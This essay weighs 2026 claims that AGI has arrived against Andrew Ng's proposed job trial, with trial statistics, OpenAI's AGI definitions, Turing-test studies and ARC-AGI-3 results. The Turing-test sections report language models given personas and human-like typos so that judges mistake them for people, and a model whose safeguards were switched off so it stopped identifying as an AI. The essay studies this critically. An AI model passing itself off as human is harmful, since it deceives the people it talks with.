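Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a more convenient drug works about as well as the established one. They set a margin beforehand, the largest shortfall they would accept, and then try to show that the new drug's shortfall is no larger. Statisticians call this non-inferiority testing. As *Through the looking glass* explains, the new drug succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above the margin.

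The illustration uses a margin of 5 percentage points, which would allow the machine to leave up to 25 callers in a hundred without a solution instead of 20, a quarter more. This margin is fairly strict by the standards of medical trials. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 points among trials that used a difference in percentages, with the middle half between 3 and 10.

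Two more choices set the risks of a wrong verdict. A one-sided error rate of 5% means that a machine exactly 5 points worse than people would pass one time in twenty. Power of 80% means that a machine truly equal to people would pass four times in five. The number of calls in each group is then

n = (a + b)² × [h(1 − h) + s(1 − s)] / d²

The values a = 1.645 and b = 0.842 come from the normal curve for a 5% error rate and 80% power. The human and machine success rates, h and s, are both assumed to be 0.8, and the margin d is 0.05. The terms h(1 − h) and s(1 − s) measure how much a yes-or-no result varies from call to call, and each equals 0.16. So n = 2.487² × 0.32 / 0.0025, or about 790 calls per group.

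*Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives the general formula, which also allows for an expected difference between the groups. If the machine really resolved 82% of calls, about 390 per group would be enough. As a check, for a 90% success rate with the same margin, error rate and power, the formula above gives 445 per group, while *artbin*, a program for planning trials, gives 457.

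Five operators could take 790 calls in a week, but those calls would not be 790 independent pieces of evidence. Calls handled by one person tend to turn out alike, because some operators are better than others. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* defines the intracluster correlation as the share of all variation that lies between groups, in this case between operators. To allow for it, the organisers multiply the number of calls by

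1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of calls per operator and r is the correlation. With 160 calls each and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 159 × 0.02, or about 4.2. The trial now needs some 3,300 calls per group, and therefore 21 operators.

With an average of 80%, a correlation of 0.02 means that the operators' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so about two thirds of them would fall between 74% and 86%. A machine compared with a single operator could pass or fail by chance, depending on which operator was chosen. Using the best of three operators, roughly what Jaffe and Sherburn did with experts, would raise the standard by almost 5 points, as much as the whole margin.

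The value of 0.02 comes from psychotherapy, where patients of one therapist also tend to have similar outcomes. *Multisite randomised controlled trial of a novel dialogical therapy* assumed that value. *Self-Harm Intervention* expected about 0.01 and no more than 0.05, because its therapists followed manuals under supervision. Call-centre staff also follow scripts, so their value may be similarly low, but the organisers would want a pilot to measure it. They would need 13 operators if the value were 0.01 and 45 if it were 0.05.

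Longer shifts do not make up for too few operators. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) advise in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* that the number of groups usually matters more than their size. At a correlation of 0.02, the trial needs at least 16 operators even if each takes a million calls.

It is less obvious how to treat the machine's own calls. *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* (Roberts, Batistatou and Roberts, 2015) covers trials in which only one group has this kind of clustering. If the machine's calls were independent of one another, 790 would be enough to compare with 3,300 human calls. But a system that learns on the job could misread the refund policy on Monday and repeat the mistake all week. The organisers should therefore train 21 fresh copies separately, each with its own 160 calls and no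 access to the others' notes. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the standard deviation in success rates between repeats was typically 3.8 points, though with about 90 calls in each repeat, chance alone could account for that.

With 3,300 calls per group, the uncertainty in the difference between the groups' resolution rates is about 3.3 percentage points. To rule out a true shortfall of 5 points, the machine's rate must therefore be no more than about 1.7 points below the people's. If the people resolve 80% of their calls, the machine must resolve at least 78.3%.

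### How many jobs

All that work shows only whether the system can do one job. Suppose it can do some share of the jobs on the list, and the organisers draw k jobs from the whole list at random. The chance that it can do all k is that share raised to the power k. Passing all k would be strong evidence against any share low enough to put this chance under 5%, so the lowest share that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, is 0.05<sup>1/k</sup>.

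| Jobs drawn, all passed | Lowest plausible share of jobs | Chance that a system equal to people passes all, at 80% power per job | The same, at 99% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | 55% | 33% | 95% |
| 10 | 74% | 11% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 1% | 82% |
| 59 | 95% | about 2 in a million | 55% |

Passing in one job supports only the claim that the system can do at least 5% of the jobs, and even that assumes the trial never passes an unfit system. If the trial passes unfit systems 5% of the time, the share the system can claim to do falls to zero when it is tested in one job, but only from 74% to 73% when it passes in ten.

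Adding jobs creates the opposite problem. A system equal to people has an 80% chance of passing each job, so it passes all ten only about 11% of the time. Ng's round of failures could then come from a system that should have passed.

The organisers could allow some failures. If seven passes out of ten were enough, a system that performs as well as humans would succeed 88% of the time, but seven passes would show only that it could pass such trials in about 39% of jobs. Collecting more evidence per job would be better. Raising the power to 99% takes about 8,400 calls per group and 53 operators, and an equal system would then pass all ten jobs about 90% of the time.

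If each job needed as many people as the call-centre test, testing ten jobs would take 530 people for a week each, though the actual number would vary by job. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $420,000. Supervisors, markers and cooperating employers would add a good deal to the cost, but the total would be small compared with what AI companies spend. The winner could then claim to match skilled workers in at least 74% of the listed jobs, which is more informative than just claiming AGI.

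### Comparing existing studies with Ng's test

Until someone runs such a trial, the available evidence comes from studies designed for other purposes. Five features show how close a study comes to Ng's proposal:

- **Undisclosed tasks.** The developers did not know the work when they built the system. Keeping the answers secret is a weaker safeguard, because developers can still prepare for a known kind of work.
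- **Several days.** One subject keeps working for days and can use on Thursday what it learned on Tuesday. A thousand ten-minute tasks do not add up to this.
- **Training with feedback.** The subject learns the job during the study, and someone corrects it.
- **Live communication.** The subject deals with people who answer back, change their minds or leave things out.
- **A skilled-human comparison.** People with relevant experience do the same work under the same conditions, and the researchers report how much those people vary.

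Two of the studies above show how differently the features can combine.

| Feature | Jaffe and Sherburn: research experiments | Tannenbaum: website sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undisclosed tasks | Yes, new and unpublished | No, the company trained the agent to sell |
| Several days | Yes, up to 120 hours per attempt | No, separate conversations over five months |
| Training with feedback | Partly, results from the subject's own experiments | No, the model stayed frozen |
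| Live communication | No, only messages to other AI agents | Yes, text chat with customers |
| Skilled-human comparison | Yes, the best expert attempt on each task | Yes, the websites' own sales staff |

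## What companies have called AGI

Ng charges that companies that say AGI is near usually mean something easier to achieve than the public has in mind. This is easiest to check for OpenAI, which has had a public definition of AGI since 2018 and for almost seven years had a contract with Microsoft that depended on a definition of AGI. OpenAI's written definitions are demanding, but the two executives who announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived did not apply them.

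### OpenAI's written definitions

Early definitions of AGI set a high standard. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition that required AGI to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's April 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is harder than Ng's test in two ways. The systems must outperform people, while Ng requires them only to do as well. The definition also doesn't exclude manual work, so read literally, it may require them to lay bricks and clean hospitals.

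OpenAI's definition of AGI tends to become easier to meet when other people repeat it. Fortune (2025) gave the company's public definition as doing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks as well or better than a human", which leaves out physical work and lets a system qualify by only matching humans. OpenAI has also used a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked the magazine which humans OpenAI meant and what the systems would be smarter at. The phrase doesn't specify either, so almost any strong system could arguably meet it.

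The definition gained legal force in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Ng recalled this incentive in his August interview.

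A later agreement between the companies, made in 2023, included a profit target in the definition of AGI. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, quoted by Willison, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder, summarising the same report, says this target was added to the older requirement about valuable work.

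Profit is a strange measure of intelligence, because a company could conceivably earn $100 billion from a system that only placed advertisements and nothing from a fully general system that it gave away. The target was still ambitious for OpenAI, which was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

Someone still had to judge whether a system was "able" to earn that much. Fortune reported that until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Under a new agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end upon verification or in 2030,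 whichever came first. Like Ng's judge, the panel would have taken the decision away from the developer. The announcement does not specify what the panel would have tested.

This arrangement lasted six months. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process had not changed. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison takes this wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

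OpenAI is not publicly known to have formally declared AGI while a declaration could have freed it from obligations to Microsoft. Its president began talking about an "AGI era" four months after the clause ended. That timing is some evidence against the idea that the contract tempted OpenAI to set a low bar. The contract may have made OpenAI more careful with the word, because a declaration would have started a dispute with Microsoft.

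### What Huang and Brockman claimed

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made the first of the 2026 claims in March, on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman proposed defining AGI as an AI that could do Huang's job, by starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, though he admitted the definition was perhaps ridiculous. He asked whether that was 5, 10, 15 or 20 years away. "I think it's now," Huang replied, according to the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. "I think we've achieved AGI."

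Huang then explained that Fridman had asked for a billion dollars, but "you didn't say forever". He said an AI agent might write a small app, a few billion people might pay 50 cents for it, and the business might fold soon afterwards. As evidence, he said that many early internet companies had done much the same with websites no more sophisticated than an agent could now produce. He gave no example of an AI that had built such a company. Fridman had started from Huang's own job, but Huang put the odds of 100,000 agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

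Later in the conversation, Huang distinguished between a job and its tasks, which supports Ng's approach. He said that by about 2020 computers were better than people at reading medical scans, yet the number of radiologists has grown. A radiologist's job is to diagnose disease, and reading scans is only one task within it. By the same reasoning, an AI's ability to do a list of tasks does not show that it can do a job. Huang also complained that early predictions had scared people away from radiology, which is similar to what Ng says about high-school students.

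Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made his heavily hedged claim on 3 September, at a briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Information Age quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people looking back might date AGI to about this model. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces another account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

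The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman defined AGI as "systems generally smarter than humans". The article attributes this phrase to OpenAI's charter, but it does not appear there. To show that AI met the charter's actual definition, Brockman would have needed evidence about most paid work.

OpenAI's evidence consisted of demonstrations and test scores. Axios reported that Astra formatted a legal contract, laid out a circuit board, filled in a draft tax return and helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. It also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles, though their makers said they were not claiming that Astra was AGI. Brockman stressed the model's ability to operate a user's computer, often at "superhuman speed". That ability is the evidence most relevant to Ng's test, but OpenAI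 chose the tasks it demonstrated, and none required Astra to learn a new job over several days.

OpenAI's official account did not use the term AGI at the launch, according to The Next Web. On a podcast shortly before the launch, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", then suggested that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least".

An earlier statement by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, fits Ng's description of a forecast with an adjustable standard better than anything Brockman said. According to The Decoder, the two said in 2025 that they wanted to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. They avoided calling this AGI, but setting the date before the standard makes it easier for a company to choose a standard it has already met.

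Huang made his second claim without a hedge on 6 September, when he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang didn't define AGI, but he mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Those numbers show how much computing power went into the model but don't measure what it can do.

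Nvidia sold those chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang could still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to want evidence beyond his word. TechSpot (2026) reports that on an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, he had called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. General intelligence, however, would not be limited to certain tasks.

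### The case that AGI is here

Other people have argued that AGI has arrived and have said what they mean by it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford made the argument in a 2023 essay, long before Astra. They pointed out that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks made the same claim in a 2026 comment in *Nature*.

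Agüera y Arcas explained his reasoning to Musser in September. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely put a sentence together. Developers train these models only to predict the next word of a text, but doing that well takes a lot of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities.

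One objection is that language does not work this way in people, since someone with brain damage may lose the ability to speak and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not cleanly separate language from reasoning, so there is no fixed limit on what a user can ask of them. They can also use other software for tasks they do poorly.

A passage that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in January contrasts language models with earlier landmarks that each had a particular purpose, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. On this view, the word "general" in AGI should refer to language models' break from such systems, and nobody needs to settle which company's model was the first to qualify.

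This is a serious challenge to Ng's test. An adult who has never worked in a call centre is generally intelligent before being trained for the job, and still is after failing at it. It is unclear why a machine should have to match a skilled worker to be called generally intelligent too. On Agüera y Arcas's account, "general" refers to the breadth of a system's abilities, and Ng has added a requirement about how skilled the system must be.

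Ng could answer that the trial also measures the ability to learn a job, which the 2023 argument leaves out. The adult can usually do this in a week. A language model's breadth comes mostly from training before anyone uses it, so a model might have enormous breadth and still be poor at picking up a new employer's procedures. Whether such a model is "general" depends partly on how the word is defined, but the ability to learn the job matters more to an employer or a student choosing a career.

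In August 2025 the advisory firm Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It predicted four stages and expected the first, "competent" AGI, to arrive between 2026 and 2030. A competent system would work effectively within one domain under close supervision and carry out related tasks over days. It would also notice gaps in its own knowledge and improve its actions through memory and self-criticism.

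Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies these criteria to Astra. Forrester gives Astra a clear pass on tool-building because it wrote its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra only just passes on learning, because it improved within a session but did not retain what it learned, and it needed a special scaffold from OpenAI to manage its memory. Forrester is least impressed with collaboration. Current models can ask questions to clarify a goal, but not reliably, and they do not adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up shared background as a colleague would.

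Forrester defined AGI, so its claim can be tested. Its first stage is odd, though, because the definition requires software that acts "across domains", while a "competent" system has to be effective only in a specific one. A closely supervised system that is good in one domain sounds like the customised call-centre specialist described earlier. The article's main evidence is a set of puzzle games, which cannot show that Astra carries out related tasks over days.

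### What the sceptics want instead

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". This criticism is correct about Huang's post, but it does not apply to Agüera y Arcas or Forrester, who gave both evidence and definitions.

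Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right that such things exist, because the abilities of AI systems are so uneven. But such a failure would count against calling Astra AGI only under a broad definition like Ng's, which requires AGI to do any intellectual task a human can. A system could fail at a child's game and still do most office jobs. Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because it is general. That objection also applies to Ng's test, at least if the judge picks only one job.

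Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. Goertzel is faulting Astra for not exceeding his own abilities, but a machine that only matched a skilled person would satisfy Ng, and many skilled people do their jobs without a creative spark.

Joscha Bach, another of the field's pioneers, objects to how the models get their abilities. In his view, a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read less and would learn better. It would not need to train on the whole internet or use vast computing power on simple questions. Ng's test does not cover anything that happened before the trial, so a system could pass without meeting Bach's standard. The two standards overlap in the training week, when a system that learns inefficiently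 would need more corrections than the human beside it.

### Who has moved the goalposts?

Forrester accuses independent critics of shifting the definition of AGI towards superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any human's. Its example is Marcus, who helped write the 2025 definition of AGI that requires the abilities of a well-educated individual. But he now argues from ten requirements in a bet, and Forrester thinks several of these look more like superintelligence. Musser says AI researchers similarly redrew the boundary to exclude machines when programs beat people at chess and Go, and again when chatbots appeared. He adds that the leading AI companies now do the opposite and try to erase the boundary.

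Some of those changes were reasonable. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, but then programs that could do nothing else played it brilliantly. Dropping chess as a sign of generality corrected that mistake. A new requirement is harder to defend if most people would fail it or if it has little to do with the ability in question.

A sceptic who holds Astra to OpenAI's 2018 charter, or to the 1997 definition, has not changed the standard either. Both are older than any of the systems in dispute and at least as demanding as Ng's test. But believers can also find support in past definitions. METR notes that a system can reach the lowest level of Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme, "emerging" AGI, by matching unskilled people. Musser concludes that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago. People have used "AGI" for both the stricter and the looser standards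 for some time, so each side can accuse the other of changing the definition.

Ng published his standard eight months before Astra, so he cannot fairly be accused of inventing it to exclude that model. But he left some details open, and unless the organisers of a trial settle them beforehand, either side could still change the standard once the result is known.

### Which claims fit Ng's description

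The table compares the main claims and the charter with the standard that Ng attributes to the public.

| Source of the standard | What would count as AGI | Would that mean AI can do most knowledge work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Very probably |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Doing many things without direct training for them | No, it could do them badly |
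| Forrester, August 2025 (first stage) | Competence in one domain under close supervision | No |
| Huang, March 2026 | Creating a billion-dollar company that need not last | No |
| Brockman, 3 September 2026 | Being "generally smarter than humans", by The Next Web's account | It depends what "smarter" means |
| Huang, 6 September 2026 | Nothing stated | Impossible to say |

Huang's March claim fits Ng's description almost exactly. He accepted a narrow definition of AGI, read it even more narrowly, and said on that basis that AGI had been achieved. Within the next two minutes, he explained how limited his claim was.

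The September claims differ slightly from the problem Ng described, in which companies publish an easier definition of AGI. An easier definition at least tells readers what a system can do, but Brockman relied on a vague definition and Huang on none. OpenAI's charter still had a much harder definition, but neither of them had to meet it.

Agüera y Arcas and Forrester use a lower standard for AGI than the public does, but they say so openly. Forrester's title includes the words "just barely competent." Readers who see only the words "AGI has arrived" could still be misled, but that is a weaker criticism than the one Ng makes of companies. Both also have something to gain, because Agüera y Arcas works for a company that sells AI and Forrester's article ends by inviting clients to book a session.

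Two executives are a small sample of an industry, and their statements don't show what they privately believe or whether Astra would pass Ng's test. Huang gave no good reason to think AGI had arrived. His claim could still be true, but checking it requires measuring what the systems can do.

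## Tests by conversation, puzzles and lists of abilities

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the September claims, has taken several existing tests of general ability. The record of such tests can also be used to check Ng's two complaints, that conversation rewards imitating people and that developers tune their models to any fixed set of questions. The first complaint is well supported. Ng is also right about published questions, but developers who know the format can prepare for hidden ones too.

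### The Loebner Prize and typing errors

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest, first held in 1991, in which judges exchanged typed messages with programs and hidden people. Each year the most humanlike program won a prize, even if it fooled none of the judges. The organisers restricted what the judges could talk about until 1995, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Each conversation lasted five minutes in 2003 and more than twenty minutes from 2004 to 2007.

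Ng's remark about typing errors probably comes from the first contest. The Economist wrote in 1992 that the winning program had succeeded partly by imitating such errors. Shieber later wrote that three judges at the same event thought a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare was a machine.

Ng goes further than this when he writes that simulated errors were "needed" to fool judges. One win in a contest with restricted topics can't show that a program without typing errors would have lost. But he seems to be right that such errors affect judges' guesses. In *A moral Turing test*, people tried to tell whether a person or a language model had written short justifications of moral and other choices, and typos were among the features that influenced their guesses. They were also less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, regardless of who actually had.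 This is another reason to hide from Ng's judge which subject is the machine.

### Passing as human in five minutes

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the best-known modern version of Turing's test. They released their results in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Each judge had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, then had to pick the human. A judge who couldn't tell them apart would pick the machine half the time.

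Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that the first two experiments involved 126 students and 158 people recruited online. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be a judge or a hidden human. They told some of the AI systems to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the systems used this persona, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, about as often as they picked the humans it competed with.

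Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. Both models were as intelligent as before, and only their instructions had changed. This supports Ng's complaint better than anything from the Loebner Prize. GPT-4o, a fairly recent model, scored 21%, no better than the 23% scored by ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that can do little besides chat.

Longer conversations made little difference. In a third experiment, 205 new participants had fifteen minutes per conversation, and GPT-5 with a persona still passed for the human 59% of the time. ELIZA's rate fell to 17%, so the judges were not simply guessing.

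People disagree about what this result means. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence* (Conffab, 2026) treats it as a "yes" to Turing's question, which it takes to be whether machines can show flexible, general competence. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and noted that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Bergen has the better argument, because the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it any more competent.

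### What free questioning revealed

Ng admires that the judge in Turing's test may ask anything and so can probe how general the subject's knowledge is. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges instead made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They tended to think a subject was human if it made small typos or didn't know something. The students judged slightly better than the people recruited online, possibly because they could ask about campus details.

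A much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), shows what free questioning can add. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation. They then ran 72,191 tests. In most of them, a judge saw a finished answer or transcript and decided whether a person or a machine had produced it. In the conversation task, according to the preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans*, judges correctly identified people's contributions 66% of the time but AI contributions only 47% of the time. The average of the two is 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

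The researchers also let judges question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo live, for up to 20 exchanges. These judges were right every time, even when the person was trying to sound like a machine. Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons. The judges could choose personal topics. The model sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI program, its replies differed from a person's in length and timing, and it handled technical terms from chemistry and physics too easily.

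When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-3-70B and switched off LLaMA's safeguards, the judges were no longer always right, though they did better in longer conversations. So the first result was partly due to GPT-3.5's tendency to identify itself.

Judges therefore learned far more from free questioning than from a transcript, which supports Ng's preference for a live judge. But they were looking for signs of a machine, and some of those signs have nothing to do with ability. They even counted knowledge of chemistry against the model, though a judge in Ng's trial would count such expertise in its favour.

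The study also found almost no correlation between how well systems imitated humans and how well they scored on ordinary measures of performance. For example, a captioning model called GIT scored higher than BLIP on caption quality, but BLIP passed for human more often. BlenderBot, an older chatbot, imitated humans slightly better than ChatGPT did. An employer choosing between these systems would learn little from their Turing test scores.

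### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. It is probably the existing test closest to Ng's idea of a secret, unfamiliar task. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls or the goal, and has to discover by trial what moves, what is dangerous and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

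The designers left out language, numbers and cultural symbols such as keys or green lights, so that knowledge from books would not help. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and use different rules from the public ones.

Players score for learning quickly. On each level, the score is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human needed and a is the number the AI needed. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. To save money, the foundation stops a system that has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it does finish earns at least 4%.

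At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, ahead of models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Since a finished level scores at least 4%, Opus had finished at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted by importance, so its low score came from failing levels and not only from playing slowly.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a typical failure. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out on the first level that an object moved as a mirror image. On the second level it discovered a new rule after 227 steps, but then began imagining rules about punching holes. ARC Prize concludes that passing an early level can hide a misunderstanding. The supervisor in Ng's call centre could likewise take an operator's good first day as proof that the operator understood the job.

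The foundation says people can solve all of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A system that scores near 100% is therefore much better at these games than an average member of the public.

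### Why Astra has two scores

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on 55 private games at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
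| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference is mostly memory. OpenAI's models reason privately before each move. The standard scaffold discards that reasoning after the move and passes on only the notes the model chose to write down. OpenAI had complained in July that the official scaffold also deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. A call-centre operator working this way would forget their thoughts after each sentence and have to rely on written notes.

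The other scaffold keeps the private reasoning and summarises the record when it gets long. With it, Astra scored over 96% even at the lowest reasoning setting, so extra reasoning mattered much less once the model had access to its earlier reasoning. This scaffold was also cheaper in every row, by between $9,000 and $29,000 a run.

The title of The Next Web's article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is an overstatement. The better scaffold contains no advice about the games, and Astra still had to work out every rule itself. OpenAI also uses the scaffold's two memory features in its own products.

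Some scaffolds do supply the strategy. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on games the researchers had not seen. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one of these, but on another Opus scored 0% with or without it. At first the foundation kept all such software off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the engineers'. Since Astra, it has reported results with both the standard scaffold and the model provider's own memory features.

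For Ng's trial, this suggests allowing any general memory system that the developers finish before the job is drawn. The human operator remembers Monday's training, so it would be odd to deny the machine a memory of it. But the organisers would need to publish which scaffold each system used, since a 37-point gap is easily large enough to reverse a verdict.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

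With the better scaffold, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra had learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than people do.

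Even so, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI. The games are small, their goals are fixed, and the same action always has the same effect, which isn't true when dealing with callers. Toby Walsh said in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the games measure "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which is only one part of human intelligence. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

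ARC Prize might not have said the same in April. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026) reported that month that Chollet thought any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The best score then rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about five months. However, Chollet had promised only evidence of progress, and ARC Prize describes Astra as a step change.

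The games also don't measure whether a system retains what it learns, which Ng's test would. Most of the games take a person a few minutes, while a worker has to keep what they learn for at least a week. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording details such as where the objects were and which controls moved them. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, points out that Astra discards this notation after use and can't build on it from one task to the next.

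The 99.9% run also cost more than human play. It cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The spending limit suggested earlier for the call centre, which ties the machine's budget to the human's wage, would have ruled out Astra's run.

### Did hiding the games work?

Keeping test puzzles private is not enough to stop developers from training models for them. The foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, asked solvers to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The foundation scored systems on private puzzles, but these resembled the public ones, so a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning.

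The foundation believes that developers did this, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the foundation had not told it which colours the puzzles use. Gemini's training data evidently included many puzzles of this kind, though not these particular ones.

Ng's complaint also applies to hidden questions if developers can guess roughly what they look like. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to fix this by making the private games different in kind from the public ones. This may have worked, since one entrant in the foundation's 2026 contest found that results on the public games did not predict results on the private ones well (ARC Prize, 2026).

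But the format has been public since a preview in July 2025, and OpenAI was studying its models' play closely by July 2026. The company could have trained Astra on thousands of invented games with the same grid and controls. ARC Prize's analysis doesn't show whether it did. The memory settings had a large effect, which suggests that much of the earlier failure wasn't due to a lack of ability. That makes special training less necessary as an explanation.

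ARC-AGI-3 seems to have prevented developers from memorising particular answers, but it is harder to tell whether a high score reflects general learning or just skill at grid games. Ng's test has an advantage here because the judge may choose from all the work that people do on computers, and a developer can't easily generate practice versions of all of it.

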